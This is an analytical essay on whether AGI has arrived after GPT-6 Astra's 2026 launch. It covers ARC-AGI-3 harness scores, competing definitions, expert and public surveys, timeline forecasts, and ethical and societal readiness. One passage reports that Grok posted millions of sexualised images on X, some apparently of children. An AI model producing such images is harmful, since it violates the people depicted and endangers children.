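According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, DeepMind's researchers placed the leading language models on the first rung, "Emerging AGI". They reserved "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by the term, for a stage that no public system had reached. A scheme with levels can register progress without anyone having to announce an arrival date. But somebody still has to decide which tasks count toward breadth, and a list heavy in office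 work would produce a different rating from one that included cooking. DeepMind has since proposed a "cognitive taxonomy", a classification of mental abilities, which is among the topics of Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, company president Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also quotes a prediction that people would later date AGI's creation to about this time, and perhaps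 to this model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials made no such claim.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra, which he said OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). He also promised 400,000 more chips. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) contrasted his post with a call for extreme caution from OpenAI's chief scientist on the same day. Huang had already said in March that "we've achieved AGI", and had more recently called the term effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*.

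Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Brockman reposted Huang's message and wrote that the AGI era had begun, whether one dated it to this model, the one before or the next. His claim is better understood as a judgment about the general direction of progress, because a claim that applies equally to three models can't rest on one model's test result. Most of Astra's critics would agree that progress has been fast.

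Brockman's view of how OpenAI got there is more relevant to multimodal AI. In the spring he had told Big Technology, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models could go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI". OpenAI was then dropping video generation to focus on language models that write code and operate computers. Its models do accept images, and operating a computer often requires reading a screen. Still, one of the most prominent people to claim that AGI is here credits text models and did not treat video generation as essential. He was defending a business decision, so his opinion is not independent evidence, but it fits poorly with the idea that each new modality is another step toward AGI.

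The AGI Society, a research association with its own journal and conference, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. It points out that neither executive had specified a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. The tests it lists include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, a test named after Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee, and one from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson based on doing human jobs. For the imitation game, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. The coffee test would require connecting Astra to a robot.

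The comparison also depends on which system a claim is about. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. As AGI Society observes, Astra cannot necessarily do everything that several systems can do together. A company might have separate models that write proofs, make films and control robots, even if none of them is general.

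### One model, two scores

Supporters of the claim relied heavily on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test puts a player into small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize tested them on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and recorded the median number of actions successful players needed on each level. A system that succeeds only by trying everything will therefore score as less efficient than people.

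ARC Prize ran Astra with two different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress the conversation when it becomes too long. The underlying model was the same, but the scores were very different:

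| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (percent) | Provider Adapter (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and the maximum reasoning. Keeping track of its earlier conclusions evidently helped more than reasoning longer about each move.

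The two scores are useful for different comparisons. A person playing the games remembers what they tried a moment ago, so the adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with people. For comparing models, 62.7 percent is the right figure because other models were tested under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8 percent under the Standard harness. Many reports compared that score with Astra's 99.9 percent with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage did so too. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

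A good harness may help other models just as much. Strands Agents, a software project, reports that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. If this self-reported figure is correct, near-perfect scores do not set Astra apart. The result fits Hendrycks and colleagues' diagnosis that memory is a central weakness. It also suggests that ordinary software can supply much of the missing memory within a single game, which is a different problem from remembering a customer's preferences for a month.

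The games test vision much less than they appear to. A person plays by watching coloured shapes on a grid, but Astra turned the games into a kind of algebra, with notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Strands Agents completed every level without screenshots. The result that drew so much attention to the AGI claim is therefore evidence that the model can learn and reason with symbols. It provides little evidence about whether images made the model more intelligent, or whether it could find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen.

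With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than humans even after they learned to solve the games, and it called the result a step change. It still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are far simpler than the real world. When it introduced the test, ARC Prize had already made clear that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

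### The case that AGI is already here

Months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published an essay in *Nature* titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". Part of their evidence was success on the Turing test. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with both another person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 more often than the person.

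Five-minute conversations are weak evidence, but the general argument doesn't depend on them. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, without examining their brains, and nobody has to be good at everything to qualify. Someone who can't hold a tune, mentally rotate a shape or, after a brain injury, form lasting memories is still generally intelligent. The memory example is the strongest reply to the zero in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. By that standard, a system seems to have enough breadth if it solves research-level mathematics problems, does a fair amount of office work and learns new games in fewer moves than most people. Mistakes would count against it no more than they do against a person.

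The comparison with amnesia has limits. People with amnesia had already spent decades learning from experience before their injury, and most would struggle to hold down a job afterwards. One can, without contradiction, call them generally intelligent and say that a machine with the same impairment isn't yet what the builders of AGI promised.

In a related complaint, the consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that critics keep moving the requirements for AGI toward superintelligence, and gives the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as an example. Marcus helped write Hendrycks's definition of AGI, but when Huang made his announcement, Marcus judged Astra by a different list of ten tasks. The complaint is partly fair, but Astra would not obviously qualify as AGI under Hendrycks's definition, which requires full marks on every ability, including memory storage.

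### The case that it isn't

Marcus drew up the ten tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage for a bet at the end of 2024. They include following an unfamiliar film well enough to answer questions about it, mastering a new video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Others require writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize or making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. According to AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

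The list has the advantage that nobody can adjust it to suit the latest model. But Forrester is right that hardly any human could manage eight of the tasks, so failing the test is poor evidence that a system lacks human-level intelligence. The film task requires both sight and hearing, while the proof task requires neither. In notes reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks as far as he knew, but Business Today reports him as saying that Astra met one or two. The proof task is plausibly one of these, given Astra's reported work in formalising the Navier–Stokes proof.

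In their reply to the essay in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that researchers originally used the term AGI for flexible competence in a wide range of situations, including new ones, and that Chen and his co-authors have replaced this with high test scores. Tests isolate a skill from the complications of real situations, and developers can train for them. Outside such tests, they say, models are sensitive to the wording of a request, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set their goals and correct their work. As evidence that the effects in real workplaces are modest, they cite an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

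Some of these points are more dated than others. ARC-AGI-3 was designed to require learning in unfamiliar situations, so Astra's score makes it harder to say that models succeed only on material they have practised. The economic estimate is a forecast made before the current models existed, and slow adoption could keep productivity low even if the systems were very capable. OSWorld 2.0 still supports the points about long tasks and human supervision, since the best model in the June comparison completed only about a fifth of the tasks.

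Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, objects to relying on any single result. He told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, a specific part of AGI, and that the "general" in the name probably means there will never be a single test. Astra's mixed results on other tests support his caution. According to The Next Web, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor on an index it has since revised. Astra's hallucination rate on a test of knowledge fell from 92 to 51 percent, but the model did worse than its predecessor on scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

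### Which part of the dispute is about facts

Aguilera Briones offers a way to separate disagreement about AI systems from disagreement about what "AGI" means. The paper groups definitions of AGI by what they measure, then applies each to the same claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The second column below gives the paper's verdicts, based on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The third adds what had changed by autumn 2026.

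| What the definition measures | Verdict on the older evidence | Change by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on many cognitive tasks | AGI | Higher scores, same verdict |
| Level and breadth, as in DeepMind's scheme | Not AGI | Depends on how many tasks Astra does competently |
| Profile on human tests, as in Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI | No newer scores on the project's website in August |
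| Efficiency in learning new skills, as in ARC Prize's definition | Not AGI | 62.7 or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but no claim of AGI from ARC Prize |
| Ability to replace paid work, as in OpenAI's Charter | Undecided | Better results on office tasks, which don't measure replaced work |
| Nothing, because the term allows no yes-or-no answer | No verdict | No verdict |

These definitions measure different things, so more evidence won't necessarily make their verdicts agree. Brockman and ARC Prize, for example, accept the same scores for Astra and differ mainly over what to call them. But the table also shows that new results can change the verdict under a single definition. In 2025 the best competition entry on an earlier ARC test scored 24 percent, and AI clearly did not qualify as AGI under a definition based on learning efficiency. After Astra, that is much less clear.

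Asking both sides to predict what a system will do can test whether their disagreement is factual. Marcus and Chen, for example, could each predict whether Astra could run a small company's accounts for three months, remember every correction and ask for help when the records conflicted. If their predictions differed, they would disagree about Astra, and a trial could show who was right. If they agreed on the prediction but not on AGI, they would be disagreeing only about what "AGI" means.

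Aguilera Briones selected and scored the definitions alone, and says that others still need to test the method. The paper's other recommendation, which is easier to apply, is to ask who wrote a definition, who benefits from the verdict, who checks it and who may change it. Huang's company sells chips used to train these models, and Brockman's sells the model. Marcus has a bet and a public reputation that depend partly on the outcome. These interests don't make the claims false, but they are a good reason to prefer criteria that people agreed on before they knew the result. The Marcus–Brundage tasks meet that condition despite their faults, and the bet runs until the end of 2027.

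## Surveys of researchers and the public

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang each gave an opinion on whether AGI has arrived. Surveys collect hundreds or thousands of opinions and show how those opinions are distributed, but a large majority can still be wrong. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded and who responds.

### Will current approaches be enough?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, ran a survey alongside a study of the field's future by 24 experienced researchers. The survey received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

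According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent of the AI researchers surveyed thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, who had said that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. But the question was about all current approaches, not just language models. Leading commercial models already accepted images by then, so many respondents may have counted multimodal training as a current approach. Respondents could have answered "unlikely" because they thought AGI needed robots or a new learning method, or because they thought it was impossible.

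The result is therefore evidence against the forecast reading, that multimodal success is a sign AGI is near, but it is barely relevant to the component and training readings. It also predates GPT-5 and later models, so some of the 76 percent may have changed their minds.

Respondents also estimated how much symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules, a system would need for human-level reasoning. About 62 percent said at least half, and 25 percent said three quarters or more. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports this as a view that neural networks alone won't match human intelligence. However, "half" is hard to define. A language model that writes a program, runs it and uses the answer combines both kinds of AI, and there is no agreed way to measure how much each contributes. Only 24 percent of respondents thought that a process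 needed a formal system and solver to count as reasoning.

### Does AI need a body?

AAAI also asked about embodiment. Of those who answered, 75 percent agreed that it was important for the future of AI research (43 percent agreed and 32 percent strongly agreed). Asked whether such research needs robots or can rely on simulated worlds, 52 percent called robotics useful and 20 percent called it essential.

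Only 31 percent of respondents chose to answer these questions, however. That is about 147 people, and AAAI itself warns that they selected themselves. If a fraction r of a group answers and a share p of those people agree, the share of the whole group that agrees must lie between

rp and rp + (1 − r).

Of the researchers surveyed, 31 percent answered the question, and 75 percent of those agreed that embodiment is important for research. The share of everyone surveyed who would agree is therefore between 23 and 92 percent. The lower figure assumes that everyone who skipped the question would have disagreed, and the upper figure assumes that they all would have agreed. Neither is likely, but 75 percent may overstate agreement because roboticists were probably keener to answer than people who work on theorem provers. Someone can also think embodiment is important for research and still believe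 that a system without a body could be generally intelligent.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, approached the subject differently. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, it asked 277 experts what share of the panel's experts would call each of seven weaknesses a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems at the end of 2030. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives these results:

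| Possible limitation | Median forecast (percent of panel) | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what it doesn't know, and learning continually | 55 | 30–70 |
| Embodiment and robotics | 50 | 30–75 |
| Generalising to new situations | 50 | 25–60 |
| Hallucination | 35 | 20–60 |
| Shallow reasoning | 30 | 20–57 |
| Working with other AI systems | 30 | 10–40 |
| Long-term memory | 20 | 10–40 |

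The top row fits Zhang Xiangyu's argument in Shanghai that learning from experience matters more than the choice between language and vision. The bottom row is more surprising, because GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. The experts evidently expected developers to mostly solve the memory problem. They disagreed most on embodiment, with a tenth of them forecasting less than 20 percent and another tenth more than 90 percent. Some optimists pointed to self-driving cars as robots that already operate on real streets. A roboticist on the panel replied that embodied AI is "severely data restricted".

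These percentages are easy to misread as probabilities. A forecaster who knew exactly what robots will be able to do in 2030 could still answer 50 if she expected the panel to split evenly over what counts as "serious". According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute made a similar mistake on another question. It asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, but described the answers as the probability of rapid progress, wording it later corrected.

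### A date for AGI

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016 with nearly identical questions. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in similar venues answered its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that, assuming science continues undisrupted, they gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but the same chance that all occupations would become fully automatable only by 2116.

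These two answers are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The change in wording moved the predicted date by 69 years, far more than the difference between most rival surveys.

AI Impacts' fourth survey gives a median of 2042 for "high-level machine intelligence", its name for the milestone about tasks. Researchers answered in December 2024, but the results appeared only in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a later date although it answered later, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that

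- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of its economically useful non-physical tasks, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with very good records in earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

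The 2050 date leaves out the one chance in five that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To include it, one multiplies:

P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year t, if before 2100).

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Interpolating between the last two rows puts the overall 50 percent mark at about 2057, but this is only approximate because it treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast.

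The definitions explain part of the gap between 2042 and 2050. AI Impacts asks when something will be feasible, whereas the institute's date is pushed later by requiring a product on sale, at a limited price, that a majority of the panel recognises as AGI. But the institute also leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier. Its date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and without that condition the gap would grow from 8 years to about 15. Some of the difference therefore probably comes from who answered. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, while only 120 of the 277 experts in LEAP's second wave were computer scientists or people from industry, and the rest were economists and staff of policy think tanks.

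80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the AGI definition used on Metaculus, a forecasting website, includes a robotics test, which a system might fail even if it could do most remote work. A system might also meet the definition without being able to carry out long projects or come up with new scientific ideas, since neither is required. The review adds that Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave a median 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048.

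A single median also hides a lot of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in the panel's forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average uncertainty within each forecaster + disagreement between forecasters.

Across all the questions, about half of the total variance came from forecasters' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them. If that also holds for AGI, the total variance is twice the average forecaster's own, and the spread is about 1.4 (√2) times as wide. The typical expert's middle range runs from 2039 to 2065, or 26 years, so the whole panel's would cover roughly 37 years. Murphy and colleagues also found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than AI company leaders do when they warn of imminent superintelligence.

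### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet check the AGI forecasts, but some of the same panel's shorter-term forecasts have already proved too cautious. The clearest case in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent after the survey closed, years earlier than forecast. Forecasts for older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading had also been too low.

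In spring 2026 the panel also forecast the length of software task that AI models would complete 80 percent of the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to do it. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the experts'.

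In LEAP's second wave, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2027. OpenAI has since proposed a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Even if mathematicians accept it, that alone wouldn't show that the panel was badly calibrated, because events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. The forecasters also disagreed a lot, and a quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance of AI doing this by 2030.

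In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, to 2047 and then 2042. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should revise now. Repeated moves in one direction can therefore suggest bias, but two are not enough to prove it, especially as different people answered each time.

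The Forecasting Research Institute avoided that problem by comparing the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with those the same people had given nine months earlier. It asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small for a period of rapid progress, and 74 percent of participants changed their answer by no more than one point.

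This record is a good reason to take the early end of the AGI forecasts seriously, but it doesn't show how many years to subtract. The same experts could be too cautious about tests and still be about right on AGI, because the institute's definition of AGI requires reliable work in every non-physical occupation. A score on programming problems can rise quickly while an agent still fails to apply a constraint in an expenses claim.

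### Who wants AGI, and on what terms

In the AAAI survey, 70 percent of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82 percent thought AGI developed by private companies should be under public control. Most apparently held both views. Two thirds of respondents worked in academia, so many would lose little if companies had to give up control.

Respondents also had to choose between pursuing AGI directly and designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77 percent chose the second. The wording favours that answer, since few people would reject a balance already described as acceptable. Asking how much risk they would accept, and for what benefit, would be more informative.

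The public is less hopeful about AI than the specialists. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel and members of the US public about AI's effects over the next 20 years:

| Expectation | Experts (percent) | Superforecasters (percent) | Public (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A somewhat or very positive effect on the United States | 57.5 | 69.8 | 42.0 |
| People will become better at solving problems | 72.7 | 69.8 | 48.6 |
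| People will become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4 | 50.9 | 66.7 |

Among experts, 58.3 percent expected people to get better at making difficult decisions, compared with 36.9 percent of the public. Another 39 percent of the public expected people to get worse. Experts and the public agreed most closely about relationships, where about two thirds of each group expected harm.

The 42 percent figure comes from a question about what people expect from AI in general rather than what they want, so it does not measure support for building AGI. Someone might expect great benefits and still want strict rules or slower development. Another person might expect harm but think the United States would be worse off if only other countries had the technology.

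The public sample also consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the US population. This corrects for too many graduates in the sample, for example, but not for the missing opinions of people who ignore surveys about AI.

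## Ethical objections and society's readiness

Many of the people surveyed expect AI to do harm as well as good. Some researchers go further and object to AGI as a goal, whether or not anyone can reach it.

### AGI as a goal for research

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that pursuing AGI makes it harder to decide which research is worth doing. It doesn't claim that AGI is impossible, and it deliberately doesn't define the term. Its sixteen authors come from universities, non-profit groups and companies including Google and Hugging Face.

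One objection to the term "AGI" is that it hides disagreement, because people who say they are working toward it may seem to share a goal when they don't. Every definition also includes a choice about what to value. OpenAI's Charter, for instance, defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so unpaid care for a frail parent may not count.

The word "general" causes similar trouble. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of it in machine learning, including handling several kinds of data, such as images and text, performing a variety of tasks, pursuing a variety of goals and succeeding on data unlike the training examples. Training a model to process audio widens the kinds of data it handles but may not change anything else on the list. The paper's term "generality debt" is the counterpart of "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts that cause extra work later.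 A company takes on generality debt when it says its system can do anything, which lets it put off deciding what the system is for. It can also put off proper testing, because nobody can test a product under its normal operating conditions if the maker says it works under all conditions.

The researchers also think that the goal encourages inflated claims, such as the claim that BriVL had "imagination". They are somewhat sceptical even of the ARC tests, because companies compete for the top score and the press amplifies the result. The confusion a year later over GPT-6 Astra's two scores fits this worry.

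People who defend the goal can argue that it should be better defined rather than replaced. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* as a serious attempt to do this, because it separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and could tie each level to specific dangers. They concede that they can't rule out a better definition solving the problem. But they argue that people often want AGI as a goal because it promises a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with the paper's recommendation to pursue many specific goals and give more people a say in choosing them. They also doubt that careful definitions can remove the hype that the words "general" and "intelligence" attract.

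The objection is convincing about the language of AGI but less so about generality itself. Inflated claims and competition for benchmark scores are also common in parts of AI research unrelated to AGI, and the paper gives examples but doesn't measure how much AGI adds to the problem. A defender can also point out that people use language models for thousands of jobs, though nobody designed them for a particular one. However, few of the general models tested for General-Level in 2025 beat the specialist models. Generality is therefore more useful in some fields than in others, which is a reason to set goals separately for each field. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "the support and benefit of human beings" if researchers insist on one overarching goal, but that is at least as vague as AGI.

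### Who may consent, and who gains

People can't consent to AGI the way a patient consents to an operation. The patient knows roughly what the surgeon will do and is free to refuse, but developers can't say in much detail what AGI would do, and nobody could opt out of living in an economy transformed by it.

Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, and someone with an incurable disease could fairly object to a stranger blocking research that might lead to a cure. A majority vote in one country would leave out people elsewhere. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues instead look for legitimacy in a process that lets people affected by the technology question and oppose its goals, and that makes those who set the goals accountable to them. At present the choice lies mostly with a few companies, partly because even the top research universities have only a fraction of the companies'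 computing power.

Those companies also expect to gain a great deal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is far from the Charter's promise to benefit everyone, although Greg Brockman says the term no longer has any contractual force. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees will soon be worth tens of millions or even billions of dollars. Many of the people who wrote the training data have received nothing, a complaint that Australian senator Jonno Duniam made on behalf of his country's writers and artists, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

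A large total gain doesn't guarantee that most people benefit. Suppose AGI raised a country's income by 10 percent but reduced the share paid as wages from 60 to 50 percent. Total wages would then go from 0.60 to

1.10 × 0.50 = 0.55

of the original income, a fall of about 8 percent. Taxes or widely held shares could return the difference to workers, but someone would have to arrange this. Whether the gains are fair therefore depends on political choices as well as on what the system can do, and the same is true of much less capable AI.

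### Voices, faces and cameras

A model that can produce sound and pictures as well as text can imitate a person's voice and appearance as well as their writing. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), played people recordings of real speakers and artificial copies of their voices. Listeners judged the copy and the original to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. They recognised a copy as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, not much better than guessing.

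At that rate, a fraudster who phoned ten families with a cloned voice would fool about four of them. The chance that all ten would notice is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent. Real calls differ from the experiment because a mother knows her son's voice well but may be too frightened to listen carefully. Even so, small improvements in people's ability to recognise a cloned voice won't solve the problem. Calling back on a known number is a better defence because it doesn't depend on how good the copy is.

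Image generators have made it much easier to produce sexual pictures of real people without their consent. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the model built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted about 3 million sexualised images on the social network X over eleven days. About 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, so chance would shift the 3 million by only about 1 percent. The bigger uncertainties are what the group counted as sexualised and how many of the pictures showed real people who had not consented. Even if only a small fraction did, that would be tens of thousands of such pictures from one product in less than two weeks.

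Cameras and microphones raise a different problem. Governments and shops have recorded people for decades, but somebody had to watch the recordings. A city with 10,000 cameras produces 240,000 hours of video a day, which would occupy 30,000 people in eight-hour shifts if each watched one screen. A multimodal model could check one frame every ten seconds instead. With 256 image patches per frame, as in the 224-by-224 photograph described earlier, that comes to

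10,000 × 8,640 × 256 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁰ tokens a day.

If processing a million tokens cost 10 cents, covering the whole city would cost about $2,200 a day. Even at ten times that price, the work would not be expensive for a government. Mistakes would be a bigger obstacle, because if the model raised a false alarm for one frame in 10,000, the police would receive 8,640 false alarms a day.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The letter shows how seriously people close to the technology take the danger, but not how much AI is already used for domestic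 mass surveillance.

The same abilities help people who cannot see. For the 2024 paper *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications for Blind and Low Vision People*, Ricardo Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had 16 participants spend two weeks using an app that described their photographs. Participants used it to learn what familiar objects looked like and to avoid touching dangerous ones, but their average satisfaction with the descriptions was only 2.7 out of 5. In a second diary study in 2025, Gonzalez Penuela and other colleagues gave 20 participants an app built on a multimodal language model, and the average rose to a little over 4. The groups and apps differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, and the scores measure satisfaction rather than accuracy. A blind person may have no easy way to notice an incorrect description, which matters a lot if the photograph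 shows a medicine label.

These benefits and harms go to different people, so one doesn't offset the other. A better description of a medicine label for a blind user doesn't compensate a woman whose colleague has made a sexual picture of her. Developers can often offer one function without the other, since a tool can help blind people without being able to undress people in photographs. But some functions are hard to separate. Software that could tell a blind person who has just walked into the room, for example, would also let a stranger identify people in the street.

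### How fast firms and jobs are changing

Societal readiness is partly a matter of speed. Workers and employers need AI to spread slowly enough for them to adjust. When something goes wrong, a society is ready if

time to notice + time to report + time to repair < time until serious harm.

US firms have been adopting AI gradually. In answer to the same Census Bureau question, about 18 percent said they used it in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* discussed this evidence in August 2026. If adoption keeps growing by half a percentage point a month, half of firms will use AI by early 2031. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. That ratio rose by about 28 percent in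 those eight months, from 18/82 to 22/78. If it keeps growing at that rate, half of firms will use AI by about the end of 2029.

Both dates come from only two measurements. A firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements also counts the same as one that has handed its accounts to an agent. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. McKinsey benefits from interest in AI because it advises companies on it, so the flat profit figure is more credible than the growth figure.

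The effect on jobs is more disputed, especially for people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, of Stanford, reported in August 2026 that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The title of their update begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and the two findings are compatible. Suppose workers of that age hold 8 percent of all jobs and a quarter of those jobs are in the most exposed occupations. A 19 percent shortfall among them would then reduce total employment by

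0.08 × 0.25 × 0.19 ≈ 0.4 percent,

which would be easy to miss in national figures and very noticeable to a new graduate.

It is harder to establish whether AI caused the gap. Many of the jobs exposed to AI are in software, where employers might have cut junior hiring because interest rates rose or because they had hired too many people earlier. Comparing similar firms that did and did not adopt AI would help, as would evidence that the gap widened most where AI could do the work unaided.

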